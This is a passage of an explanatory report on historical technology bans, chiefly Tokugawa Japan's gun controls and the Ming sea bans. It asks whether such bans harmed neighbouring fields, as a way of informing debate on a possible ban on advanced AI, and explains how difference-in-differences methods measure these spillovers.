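# Long-lasting technology bans in history and what they did to neighbouring fields

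## What counts as a technology ban, and how could it affect other fields?

A technology ban is any lasting public restriction that aims to stop or sharply limit a technology, or does so in practice. It may be an outright prohibition, a licensing rule, a limit on funding, or a body of regulation that grows until nobody can afford to comply. Governments have kept such restrictions for decades and sometimes centuries. The Tokugawa shoguns controlled firearms in Japan, the Ming emperors forbade their subjects to trade overseas, and Ottoman and Catholic authorities restricted the printing press. The United States has tightened safety rules for nuclear power and once limited funding for research on embryonic stem cells.

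Some people propose banning the development of advanced artificial intelligence for decades. Past technology bans offer evidence on whether this would also stall the science around it. One view is that it would, because so much modern research depends on computing that no government could stop AI development without stopping much of that research too. Another is that a ban would stifle only AI, while the rest of science and industry carried on much as before.

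The target field is the technology or research that a restriction is meant to limit. An adjacent field lies outside the restriction but shares knowledge, people, equipment, suppliers or customers with the target field, as nuclear medicine does with nuclear power. A spillover is a change, good or bad, that the restriction causes in an adjacent field.

### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions differ in what they leave legal, and adjacent fields depend on what remains. A restriction on use or ownership limits who may hold or operate a device but leaves the knowledge behind it unrestricted. Tokugawa Japan is the standard example. *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog essay on technologies that societies held back, repeats the popular description of a 250-year firearms ban, though the shogunate largely controlled guns by licensing gunsmiths and gun owners.

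In an extract from *Army of None* (2018) included in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the military analyst Paul Scharre argues that complete bans on a weapon have fared better than rules about how armies may use it. He contrasts the bans on chemical weapons and blinding lasers with the limits on submarine warfare and incendiary weapons, which have a poor record. He attributes the difference partly to simplicity, because a rule like "no gas" is clear to everyone. A rule that people ignore is also unlikely to have much effect on neighbouring fields.

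The Ming *haijin*, or "sea ban", forbade private subjects to trade or travel overseas but left inland shipping and the court's own voyages lawful. Modern export controls also restrict trade. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets states export nuclear material only where international inspectors apply safeguards in the receiving country.

Under controls on printing, a scholar may still observe and calculate but cannot freely circulate the results. Such limits can cover more than the danger that prompted them. According to the AI Safety Fundamentals compilation, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept secret the data on making atomic weapons and on using fissionable material to produce power. A measure against the spread of bombs therefore also covered the working knowledge of civilian reactor engineers.

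A limit on public funding leaves the research legal. Human embryonic stem cells (hESC) are cells from early human embryos that can develop into any cell type of the body. When the US government restricted federal money for work on them in 2001, companies, private donors and individual states could still pay for the same experiments. A restriction on research itself goes furthest, because it leaves no lawful way to continue the work. The Soviet Union imposed one on genetics in 1948, and some proposals for an AI ban would also restrict research.

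Regulation can also end a technology without outlawing it. According to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements until new nuclear plants in the United States became uneconomic. The essay calls this a regulatory ratchet, in which officials repeatedly tighten safety rules and seldom relax them. How much of the industry's trouble the ratchet explains is disputed.

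Many technologies go undeveloped or fall out of use without a ban. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years before 1733, apparently because nobody thought of it, and Verfassungsblog attributes the early decline of the electric car in the United States to taste. Other cases are harder to classify. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list of technologies that somebody had strong reasons to develop but did not, includes geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. No law forbids it outright, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back experiments. The list also includes vaccine challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers. The obstacle to these trials is the ethics review boards that a 1974 US statute created, so they come much closer to being banned by a public rule. The distinction matters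 because if a technology fades when buyers lose interest, later problems in neighbouring fields are not evidence about the effects of bans.

### Channels of spillover

A restriction can affect a neighbouring field in several ways, most directly by reducing the knowledge available to it. For example, if nobody builds new reactors, a metallurgist who studies how radiation weakens steel has less research to read.

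The effects of losing training and people take longer to appear. Between 1945 and 1980 Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, produced the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system. After antitrust law broke up the Bell System in 1982, its research community fragmented. AI Impacts thinks it plausible that some later inventions were never made as a result. This is a reasonable guess, though nobody can count such inventions.

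A ban can also affect other fields through shared equipment and suppliers. A forge that makes reactor vessels may close when the orders stop, and a shipyard that bought its propeller shafts there must then find another supplier. The tools that survive also affect the direction of research. Verfassungsblog mentions the "hardware lottery", the idea that a line of research succeeds or fails depending on the machines and money already in place, and suggests that this may have set early neural networks back by decades. Customers matter as much as suppliers. A chartmaker who sells to overseas merchants loses his living under a sea ban, even though charts remain legal.

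Fear of breaking a restriction can deter people from activities well outside its scope. According to Verfassungsblog, investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A researcher in a permitted field may likewise avoid any topic that a hostile official could mistake for the forbidden one.

Displacement is the movement of people, money or ideas from the target field to other places, fields or methods. It can help an adjacent field. In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA gave up its ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing, including the modelling of nuclear explosions.

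People disagree about whether a ban drives research, and the people doing it, to countries with looser rules. Many worry that it does, but AI Impacts argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that a cluster destroyed by regulation typically does not re-form abroad. It supports this with examples rather than a count of how often clusters re-form. If this argument is right, a ban in the leading country removes more knowledge from the world than it would if the research moved abroad, but it also leaves more skilled people at home for neighbouring fields to hire.

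A ban can affect a neighbouring field in several of these ways at once, and the effects may offset one another. If the field holds steady after a ban, it may have been unaffected, or it may have lost knowledge but gained many recruits.

### How to measure a spillover

Comparing an adjacent field before and after a ban is not a reliable way to judge the ban's effect, because other conditions may have changed at the same time. The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook on assessing public programmes, illustrates the problem with an invented case. Farmers who receive small loans harvest 1,000 kilograms of rice per hectare before the scheme and 1,100 afterwards, so the loans seem to have added 100. But if a drought struck in the year the scheme began, the harvest would have fallen below 1,000 without the loans, and their true effect would be larger than 100. If the weather had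 improved instead, the true effect would be smaller.

The evaluator needs to know the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the restriction (or, for the farmers, without the loans), but nobody can observe it. The handbook calls the earlier harvest a "counterfeit" counterfactual. It uses the same word for simply comparing people who joined a programme with people who did not, because the two groups may have differed from the start.

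Difference-in-differences combines these two faulty comparisons into a better one. It takes the change in a restricted group and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar unrestricted group. Suppose weather scientists in Country A and Country B have been using airships to take measurements, and then Country A bans airships and Country B does not. The outcome is the number of weather science papers in each country per year.

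| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (ban) | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Country B (no ban) | 80 | 130 | +50 |

Country A's output of weather science papers rose by 20 a year after the ban, while Country B's rose by 50, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 20 − 50 = −30. Had A's output grown as B's did, it would have reached 150 papers a year. The ban therefore reduced A's output by an estimated 30 papers a year, a fifth of what it would otherwise have published. Simpler comparisons understate this loss. Comparing A before and after the ban shows a gain of 20 papers and no sign of harm, and comparing the two countries after the ban puts A only 10 papers behind.

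Using B's growth to estimate how A would have grown without the ban relies on an assumption economists call parallel trends, which is that the restricted group would have followed the same trend as the unrestricted one if there had been no ban. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway, 2022) sets out the usual reasoning behind it. Without the policy, each group's outcome is the sum of a fixed group effect, a time effect common to all groups, and chance. Subtracting each group's outcome before the policy from its outcome afterward removes the group effect, and subtracting the unrestricted group's change from the restricted group's removes the time effect. This leaves the effect of the policy, plus noise.

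The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes the two effects add together. As Callaway notes, economic theory often gives no reason why they should. The same four numbers give a different loss if scientific output grows by percentages instead. B's rise from 80 to 130 is 62.5 per cent, so A would have reached 162.5 papers, and the loss is 42.5 rather than 30.

Researchers can test the assumption but cannot prove it. They usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the policy. The World Bank handbook also recommends placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. It cites a study of Argentina by Galiani, Gertler and Schargrodsky (2005). Child mortality had been falling at about the same pace across the country, but after 1995 it fell faster in municipalities that privatised their water supply, with a total effect of about 8 per cent. Deaths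 from infectious and parasitic diseases accounted for the difference. Deaths from accidents were not linked to privatisation, as one would expect if water was the cause. For a technology ban, the equivalent placebo is a science that shares nothing with the target field. If that science declined as much as the neighbouring field, the ban is probably not the explanation.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) points out that even when trends run parallel before a policy, they can diverge after it for unrelated reasons. This is a serious problem for historical bans, because rulers often impose them during wars, changes of dynasty or religious conflict, any of which could depress science on their own. The start date can also be uncertain. AI Impacts dates the rejection of nuclear power to a cancelled plant in 1964 for the United States, a referendum in 1987 for Italy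 and a government decision in 2011 for Germany. Choosing a different event would change which years count as before the ban. If researchers saw the ban coming and left early, the figure for the years before it is already too low, and the estimate understates the harm.

A ban can also look more harmful than it was if the scientists it displaces move into the comparison group. Suppose that 10 of Country B's 130 papers come from scientists who left Country A because of the ban. Without the ban, B would have published only 120, so the estimated loss in A should be 20 papers, not 30. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, derives the general rule that when a policy also affects the comparison group, the estimate errs in the direction opposite to that effect. The same error occurs within one country if the "unrelated" field used for comparison has hired people the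 ban displaced.

One remedy is to choose a comparison group too distant for the policy to reach, but distant groups tend to be less similar to the group being studied. Butts discusses two studies of American tax incentives for poor neighbourhoods. The study with faraway comparison areas found large falls in poverty, while the one that used areas within 1,000 feet found no significant effect. He shows that benefits spilling across the boundary could explain the difference. Such spillovers are hard to avoid when the comparison group is an adjacent field, which by definition shares people and tools with the target field.

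### The problem of famous cases

Measuring how a ban affected other fields requires figures from before and after it, and few exist for the older cases. The alternative is to reason from well-known episodes, but these are well known because they are dramatic, so they may not be typical.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars trying to explain rapid economic growth had studied a handful of fast-growing countries, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil. All of them suppressed or controlled organised labour, so the scholars concluded that this helped growth. When Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on labour repression, the relationship disappeared, because slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. Choosing only East Asian countries produced the same false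 relationship, because that region happened to grow unusually fast. So a sample can be biased even if nobody chose it by outcome, as long as it was chosen by something correlated with the outcome.

A list of famous bans is likely to exaggerate the harm to neighbouring fields, because a ban followed by visible decline is more memorable than one after which neighbouring crafts carried on as usual. There is also a bias the other way, because some harm goes unrecorded. Verfassungsblog observes that technologies nobody built tend to survive only as obscure footnotes, and a science that never began because its parent technology stopped would leave even less of a trace.

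Case studies can still be useful. *Insights and Pitfalls*, David Collier and James Mahoney's article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that such criticism often stalls in disputes about what the outcome is and which cases belong in the comparison. For technology bans, the outcome is the state of the adjacent field, not the fate of the target field, and the useful comparison is with the same field in places that had no ban. A case can also provide evidence on the channels, such as where the displaced people went and whether the suppliers closed.

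| Case | Dates | What the authorities restricted | Who enforced it | Adjacent fields to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | 1600s to 1860s | Making and owning guns, through licences | The shogunate and regional lords | Metalworking, gunpowder making |
| Seafaring in Ming China | 1371 to 1567, with later Qing bans | Private overseas trade and travel | The imperial court and coastal officials | Shipbuilding, navigation, mapmaking |
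| Printing in the Ottoman Empire | 1485 or 1515 (both disputed) to 1727 | Printing in Arabic script | The sultan's government | Astronomy, medicine, geography |
| Printing in Catholic Europe | 1559 to 1966 (the Roman Index of Prohibited Books) | Printing and reading of listed books | Church censors, inquisitions, Catholic rulers | Astronomy, natural philosophy |
| Nuclear power in the United States | 1970s onward | New reactors, through tightening safety rules | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nuclear medicine, materials science, fusion research |
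| Embryonic stem cells in the United States | 2001 to 2009 | Federal funding for work on newly made hESC lines | The White House and the National Institutes of Health | Cell reprogramming, developmental biology |
| Genetics in the Soviet Union | 1948 to the mid-1960s | Research and teaching | The Communist Party and the agricultural academy | Plant breeding, medicine, molecular biology |

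## Did Tokugawa Japan give up guns, and did related crafts decline?

Popular histories often credit the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, with leading the country to abandon firearms. The idea comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese mastered the gun after 1543, stopped using it after 1637 and lived almost without guns for more than two hundred years. The book came out during the Cold War and probably appealed to readers who hoped the world might give up nuclear weapons too.

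The Japanese mastered the gun. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a guide from the ministry in charge of tourism (MLIT), Portuguese traders sheltering from a storm in 1543 sold two matchlock muskets to the lord of Tanegashima, a southern island. (A matchlock fires when a burning cord touches the powder.) He ordered a swordsmith to copy them, and Japanese smiths were soon making thousands. Conlan (2003) doubts that Japan's history with guns began there, since a visitor from the Ryukyu kingdom, now Okinawa, had startled a crowd in Kyoto with a firearm in 1466. But the spread of guns after 1543 is not in dispute. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, notes that one northern lord brought a force of about 2,700, including 1,200 gunners, to the battle of Sekigahara in 1600.

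Perrin's account of what happened next conflates three claims. The first, that guns disappeared, is false. The second, that the shogunate controlled gun-making and the trade shrank, is largely true. The third, that gun design stopped improving, is nearly true, but historians disagree about the reason.

### Guns in the villages

Japanese historians have criticised Perrin since the 1980s for ignoring the archives. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises their findings in English. The lord of Kumamoto surveyed major parts of his domain and found 1,630 guns in villagers' hands in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, so ownership there rose during the years when Perrin says guns vanished. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors only 200. On Shiiba mountain in the south, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and by 1836 the villages there had 586.

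The belief that rulers disarmed the villages rests partly on the "sword hunt" of 1588. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan shortly before the Tokugawa took power, ordered villagers to hand over swords, bows, spears and firearms. Enomoto explains that in practice officials cared mostly about who carried swords, because a pair of swords marked a man as a warrior. After the Amakusa uprising of 1637–38, one of the few large revolts of the period, the local lord took 324 guns from the surviving rebels in his territory, but his successor returned them in 1639.

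Villagers wanted guns mainly to protect their crops. Howell (2009) argues in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* that people regarded guns as farm tools for frightening or killing boar and deer, and that villagers clearly treated them as weapons again only from the 1840s. A common estimate is that the country had 150,000 to 200,000 guns, but Howell warns that the true number could be far higher because the estimate is based on the size of the warrior class.

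Villagers kept these guns under restrictions. A farmer's gun nominally belonged to his lord, and the village decided who could be trusted with it. Enomoto describes a village that refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish. Officials also seized guns on a large scale. Galindo García breaks down 1,040 guns inspected in Matsumoto, probably in the 1687 count. Owners had registered 439 for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence, and officials confiscated the other 500. Perrin's critics are right that guns remained common, but the shogunate also enforced its controls.

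Enomoto traces the near absence of guns in Japan today to the Allied occupation after 1945, which ordered the police to disarm the defeated population.

### The decline of the gun trade

In 1607 the shogunate made Nagahama, the district around the gunsmiths' village of Kunitomo, the only authorised centre for making guns and gunpowder. According to Galindo García, its smiths could not travel to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first reporting to the government in Edo, now Tokyo. In return they received a stipend whether or not they made any guns, which removed the temptation to sell illegally.

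The monopoly was less complete than this suggests, because the port city of Sakai went on making guns in greater numbers. Its smiths produced about 290 a year in the 1620s and 3,883 in 1653. Galindo García gives two conflicting figures for their annual output around 1700, about 500 and fewer than 50. The number of gunsmiths in Sakai fell from 67 in 1695 to about 20 in 1715.

The Nagahama figures are harder to use because it is unclear whether they are period totals or yearly numbers. Galindo García reports 387 matchlocks for 1625–1673 and 284 for 1706–1714, and presents this as a decline. If these are totals for each period, they show a rise from about 8 guns a year to about 32. A blog post by lupusyonderboy, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, treats nearly identical numbers as yearly orders, which would mean a decline. Until someone settles this, the Sakai figures are the better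 guide.

Sakai's best years for gunmaking came nearly four decades after the last great siege of the civil wars, in 1615, and nearly five after the rule of 1607. Neither peace nor the early controls had ended the trade. Production then fell most sharply after new restrictions on village guns around Edo in 1657, and again after the shogun Tsunayoshi extended such rules across the country in the 1680s. This timing is good evidence that regulation caused much of the decline in the official centres.

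Some of the work also moved to village smiths, who took over local orders while the smiths of Kunitomo and Sakai waited for official approval. Kunitomo's smiths could not accept private commissions until 1731, and Sakai's could not until 1746. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* describes how the lord of Sendai, in the north, secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade and then set up a hidden gun works at home. Guns made in such places do not appear in Sakai's figures, so the national decline was probably smaller than Sakai's.

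### Why gun design stood still

European gunsmiths replaced the matchlock with the flintlock, which makes its own spark, and later with percussion caps and cartridges loaded at the breech. Japanese smiths made none of these changes, and matchlocks remained the only handheld firearm in the country until 1854. The smiths did make barrels lighter, put screws in the locks, and work on the guns' appearance. MLIT's *Guns as Status Symbols* describes shogunal gunsmiths producing ornate muskets for important officials to display.

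Alexander Astroth is one of the few scholars to defend part of Perrin's account. In passages quoted by lupusyonderboy, he argues that the shogunate deliberately ended both gun manufacture and innovation. He says it prevented the daimyo, the regional lords, from buying guns at home or abroad, and once they were disarmed it had no need for better guns of its own. The historians Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman think peace is a sufficient explanation, with Totman writing that guns "went out of style because war ended."

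Several facts favour peace over the shogunate's restrictions as the reason Japan kept the matchlock. The shogun was free to ignore his own restrictions, and flintlocks had been known in Japan since 1643. A Dutch captain presented one to the shogun Yoshimune in 1721, yet flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities. Farmers had little use for a faster gun against boar. In lecture slides on the end of the Tokugawa period, the historian Toru Hoya contrasts Europe's close formations with the Japanese emphasis on individual marksmanship. A flintlock is most useful in close formations, where a matchlock's burning cord can set off a neighbour's powder. Smiths at the hidden works in Sendai had escaped the shogunate's supervision and still did not replace the matchlock, which also counts against Astroth.

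On the other hand, at least one lord, in Sendai, wanted more guns than the shogunate would allow. If several lords had been free to compete, one of them might have paid for a better design. This is the strongest part of Astroth's case, but it implies that the shogunate's controls mattered because they removed demand, which is close to what his opponents say about peace. The controls also helped to keep the peace, so the evidence cannot cleanly separate the two causes. Lost demand still explains the neglect of the flintlock better than any rule about workshops does.

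The stagnation ended when foreign navies and civil war threatened the shogunate. Howell (2024), in *Technology, Military Reform, and Warfare in the Tokugawa-Meiji Transition*, describes the fighting around the shogunate's fall as the first large-scale conflict in the archipelago in two centuries. By then the old guns were badly outclassed. Hoya recounts a contest before the lord of Satsuma in 1865 in which matchlock experts mostly missed a metal target 200 yards away. An eleven-year-old boy with an American breech-loading rifle sent every bullet halfway into the metal.

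### Metalworking and gunpowder

Metalworking was the field closest to gun-making. Galindo García notes that some gunsmiths who ran short of orders switched to making swords or tools, while others left Nagahama for busier towns. This displacement may have helped the trades they joined. Those who stayed had repairs to do. Howell cites a 1729 bill in which a Kunitomo smith charged one village more than 11 gold *ryō* for mending 35 guns, seven of which needed new barrels.

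Restrictions on sharing knowledge could have done more harm than the loss of orders. The shogunate warned Nagahama's smiths not to reveal their methods, although secrecy was also a custom of the craft. According to the Kunitomo Gun Museum's *Ikkansai Kunitomo*, masters taught only apprentices who had sworn not to repeat what they learned. In 1818 Matsudaira Sadanobu, a former senior official of the shogunate, broke with this secrecy by commissioning a manual clear enough for any competent blacksmith to follow. Russian ships had appeared off the coast, and he wanted guns made in quantity.

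Rearmament in the 1850s gives a rough test of how much skill had survived. Hoya reports that in 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 muskets on a Dutch pattern at its Yushima armoury, and that contractors had made 8,000 by 1861. Most muskets of this type in Japan were made domestically, so smiths still knew how to work iron. But Japan had to import breech-loading rifles and could not match the latest European cast-steel cannon. Those weapons came from mechanised factories and a steel industry, which Japan lacked for reasons that went well beyond gun control.

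Gunpowder came under the same rules as guns in 1607, and from 1632 the shogunate appointed magistrates to supervise it. Knowledge of powder-making survived in the schools that taught warriors marksmanship, whose scrolls covered both subjects. Eight schools produced 72 scrolls between 1608 and 1621, and by the end of the Tokugawa period there were more than 200 schools. Powder also had a peaceful use in fireworks. Displays over the Sumida river became a summer custom in Edo, and the fireworks house Kagiya traces its founding to 1659. Some of its competitors may have come from the gun trade, but the popularity of fireworks is not enough to show that many powder-makers switched to making them.

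### Kunitomo's air gun and telescope

The career of the gunsmith Kunitomo Ikkansai (1778–1840) is the most striking evidence that a neighbouring craft stayed active. In 1818, according to the Kunitomo Gun Museum, a doctor showed him a broken Dutch air gun that no Japanese craftsman had been able to mend. He repaired it, decided he could do better, and delivered a gun of his own design the next spring. Several lords ordered copies. In 1834 he weighed an air gun at different stages of pumping and found that air has weight, which the museum believes no one in Japan had realised before. Other craftsmen used compressed air in a lamp and in a fountain for washing sake cups.

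Kunitomo also built reflecting telescopes, which gather light with curved mirrors, after seeing a Dutch telescope at a lord's residence. When Kyoto University researchers took one apart in the 1990s, they found the mirror almost as bright as new, according to The Japan Times' *first reflecting telescope still holds its own* (1998). He used one of these telescopes to draw sunspots on 156 days in 1835 and 1836. *Revisiting Kunitomo's Sunspot Drawings during 1835-1836 in Japan* (Fujiyama, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2019) compares the drawings with those of Heinrich Schwabe, a leading German observer of the time. Kunitomo drew the spots much too large and tended to record fewer groups than other observers. Still, the number of groups and the area they covered rose and fell together in his drawings (a correlation of 0.71) nearly as closely as in Schwabe's (0.82), and he recorded the increase in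 solar activity then under way.

Gun control probably did not push Kunitomo into science. He built his telescopes more than two centuries after the rules of 1607, and he had not left a dying trade. The Hikone Castle Museum's *Reflecting Telescope* notes that the Hikone domain was ordering guns from him in the 1830s or early 1840s. More plausibly, the controls helped instrument-making by accident, because the stipends kept families of skilled metalworkers in one village for generations, and Kunitomo inherited a post as an official gunsmith there.

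Japan would have had telescopes without Kunitomo. The museum calls him the first person in the country to observe sunspots, but *Iwahashi Zenbei's Sunspot Drawings in 1793 in Japan* (Hayakawa, Iwahashi and colleagues, 2017) documents a viewing party that saw five sunspots four decades earlier. The guests used a telescope built by Iwahashi Zenbei, a glass craftsman who had copied Dutch imports. Lords and scholars bought Iwahashi's telescopes, and Ino Tadataka used one to make the earliest measured map of Japan. Kunitomo, by contrast, died without a successor in his village or a sponsor to turn his ideas into an industry.

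### Gun control and the closed country

Both men worked from Dutch models, so the shogunate's separate restrictions on foreign goods and books are more likely than its gun laws to have limited Japanese science.

| Restriction | Main dates | Fields most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Making and owning guns | 1607 onward; tighter from 1657 and the 1680s; partly eased from 1731 | Metalworking, gunpowder |
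| Foreign trade and travel | Overseas travel banned in 1635; Portuguese expelled in 1639; ports reopened in the 1850s | Instruments, new weapon designs |
| Foreign books | Banned by list in 1630; eased in 1720 | Astronomy, mathematics, medicine |
| Large ships | Size limit in 1635; lifted in 1853 | Ocean-going shipbuilding, navigation |

The rules on books targeted Christianity. In 1630 the shogunate banned a list of Chinese works connected with Jesuit missionaries, some of which explained Western mathematics and astronomy. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune admitted books that did not promote the religion. Scholars later began to read Dutch as well, and in 1774 a group of physicians published a Japanese translation of a Dutch anatomy text. The shogunate opened a permanent observatory in the Asakusa district of Edo in 1782. The observatory was used to prepare the first Japanese calendar to incorporate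 Western astronomy, according to *Observatory Dome (Treatise on the Kansei Calendar)* (2014), from Japan's national observatory (NAOJ).

All this happened while gun licences remained in force, so gun control evidently did not prevent it. The order of events suggests that the book rules had been the greater obstacle, but the dates alone cannot prove this, because Yoshimune also relaxed some of the gun rules and a ruler who wanted a better calendar might have promoted astronomy anyway. The stronger evidence is that astronomers needed foreign books and lenses, whereas their work on a new calendar did not depend on how many muskets Sakai was making.

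For weapons, the two kinds of restriction are harder to separate. Limits on trade kept foreign guns from the lords, and Astroth counts this as part of how the shogunate disarmed them. The limit on ships had nothing to do with firearms, so any loss of skill in building ocean-going vessels would be an effect of Japan's limits on shipping and overseas travel, not of gun control. Those limits were also a separate policy from China's sea ban.

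None of the historians discussed here measures how gun control affected other crafts. Enomoto and Galindo García count guns, and Galindo García also counts gunsmiths, but neither gives a series for the output of tools, gunpowder or instruments. There is also no Japan without controls to compare against, though differences in how strictly lords enforced the rules might offer a partial substitute. A historian could compare the number of toolmakers in strict and lax domains before and after 1657, provided that the registers survive and that displaced smiths did not move between them. Until someone does this, there is no figure for how much gun control harmed or helped Japanese metalworking. The skill of the musket-makers of the 1850s is only indirect evidence that the harm was limited.

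## Did the Ming sea bans end Chinese seafaring and hold back related knowledge?

China began to restrict seafaring more than 250 years before Japan did. The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) took three measures, each for different reasons: it banned private overseas trade and travel from 1371, ended the state's own voyages in the 1430s, and occasionally limited the size of ships. Popular accounts merge these into one story, in which the Ming sent the largest fleet in the world as far as Africa, then scrapped its ships, closed its coast and let Europe overtake China. Chinese merchants kept sailing to Southeast Asia under all three measures, often illegally.

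### The three restrictions

Hongwu, the first Ming emperor, imposed a sea ban, or *haijin*, that outlawed private sea trade and barred his subjects from going to sea for any reason. Offenders could be executed and their families banished. Zurndorfer (2023), in *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia*, explains the ban as a response to raiders from the Japanese islands, who stole grain along the Chinese coast and kidnapped villagers to sell as slaves. Hongwu may also have wanted to keep precious metals in the country while he introduced paper money, and some historians see a Confucian preference for farming over commerce as another motive.

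Foreign trade stayed legal if it took the form of tribute. A foreign ruler sent envoys with gifts, the emperor gave presents in return, and merchants who came with the envoys could sell goods through government brokers. Missions from Southeast Asia went to Guangzhou, those from the Ryukyu kingdom to Quanzhou, and those from Korea and Japan to Ningbo.

Between 1405 and 1433, while private voyages were illegal, the court eunuch Zheng He led seven state expeditions, some of which reached the Persian Gulf and East Africa. According to the teaching journal Education About Asia, a typical fleet had over 300 vessels and 28,000 people. Macmillan's *Zheng He's Voyages*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual explanation for why the expeditions ended, which is that officials complained of high costs and modest returns.

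Siu (2023), in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, doubts that the voyages lost money, and estimates that the court made a gross profit of at least 700 per cent on the pepper it resold in China. But the emperor kept the profits, while his civil officials had to raise the money for the ships. The officials prevailed after a child came to the throne in 1435. The court stopped paying for its own fleets, which created no offence or penalty. When a later emperor considered new voyages, senior officials ordered the old records destroyed.

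The Ming restricted ships in stages. The sea ban already made it a crime to build an ocean-going junk. According to Macmillan, the remaining ships with three or more masts were broken up for lumber after 1474 because of the same complaints about cost. In 1525 the Ministry of Justice outlawed two-masted ships, and in 1551 the court banned even fishing boats. By then the main worry was smuggling and piracy, and anyone who used such a ship for foreign trade faced the penalties of the sea ban.

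### How strictly officials enforced the ban

Ending the state voyages weakened the ban on private ones. Siu points out that in 1431, when the emperor was planning another expedition, he refused a request from Zhejiang province to let coastal people fish. In 1437, with the fleets gone, the court approved the same request from another region. Fishing gave smugglers cover, and private traders took over business the state had abandoned.

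| Period | Policy at court | Practice on the coast |
|---|---|---|
| 1371 to mid-1430s | Private voyages forbidden; state fleets sail until 1433 | Few known smuggling gangs |
| 1437 to 1448 | Fishing allowed again in some waters | Smuggling grows |
| 1449 to 1460 | Ban reissued three times in response to piracy | Local officials tolerate trade; Fujian gains legal coastal shipping |
| 1470s to 1510s | Overseas voyages still forbidden | Zhejiang gains legal coastal shipping; foreign merchants trade in Guangdong |
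| 1520s to 1547 | Two-masted ships outlawed | Smugglers' island bases flourish |
| 1548 to 1567 | Crackdown, at its harshest from 1550 | Piracy surges |
| From 1567 | Licences for private trade, except with Japan | Piracy falls; more ships sail than the licences allow |

Local officials had good reasons to ignore smuggling, since trade enriched their provinces and sometimes the officials themselves. Siu found that most cases of smugglers caught by the government between 1368 and 1529 involved local bureaucrats or military officers. Tolerance varied by place. According to Nakajima, smuggling to Southeast Asia expanded around Zhangzhou Bay in Fujian in the early sixteenth century, while foreign ships with no connection to tribute began to gain entry to the Pearl River estuary near Guangzhou.

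By the 1540s the illegal trade was huge. *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China* (Kung and Ma, 2014) cites a count of more than 130 Chinese merchant groups, many of them armed. The most powerful leader, Wang Zhi, allegedly commanded several hundred ships. Later in the century, raw silk that cost 100 ounces of silver near the Yangzi could fetch 500 in the Philippines, which helps explain why the threat of execution did not deter people.

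Then the government began to enforce its law. In 1548 and 1549 Ming forces sank more than 1,200 boats and killed hundreds of smugglers. Around 1550 officials put coastal households into groups of ten, and if anyone in a group traded illegally, all ten households could be executed. Kung and Ma found no systematic record of how many people died under this rule.

A new emperor legalised most private trade in 1567. Historians have usually seen this as a surrender to the coastal population, but Lim, in *From Haijin to Kaihai*, argues that the previous emperor's court had already been gradually moving towards limited private trade.

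### Piracy during the crackdown

Kung and Ma provide the best quantitative evidence on the sea ban. They used the court's official annals to count pirate attacks on each of China's 33 coastal prefectures for every year from 1371 to 1640. For nearly two centuries, pirates attacked the entire coast about once a year. Between 1550 and 1567 they attacked more than 30 times a year, and afterwards the number fell back. More than 80 per cent of the pirates were Chinese, and most of them had been merchants.

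If the crackdown had turned merchants into pirates, attacks should have risen most where there was most to trade. Silk was the most sought-after export, so Kung and Ma measured a prefecture's trade potential by whether the court had set up a silk bureau there. It had done so in 11 of the 33 prefectures. Kung and Ma used difference-in-differences to compare these silk centres with the rest of the coast.

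They describe the rise in attacks as 1.3 times greater in the prefectures more suitable for silk, but the underlying estimate, 1.308, is a number of attacks rather than a ratio. After 1550 the gap between a silk centre and another prefecture widened by about 1.3 attacks a year. With some 30 attacks a year along the coast, this implies roughly 1.8 a year on each silk centre and 0.5 on each of the others. After 1567 the gap narrowed by 1.307, returning almost exactly to its old level.

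Silk centres might have attracted pirates simply because they were rich. Kung and Ma therefore used soil to predict where silk centres were. Silkworms eat mulberry leaves, mulberry trees grow best in loam, and neither trade nor piracy can change soil texture. Loam also suits wheat, so they controlled for how well each prefecture could grow staple crops and how much grain tax it paid. With this method, the estimate rose to about three extra attacks a year. The original result also held when they measured trade potential by old ports or by urban population, when they looked only at 1522 to 1572, and when they allowed for the growth of European shipping and the civil wars in Japan.

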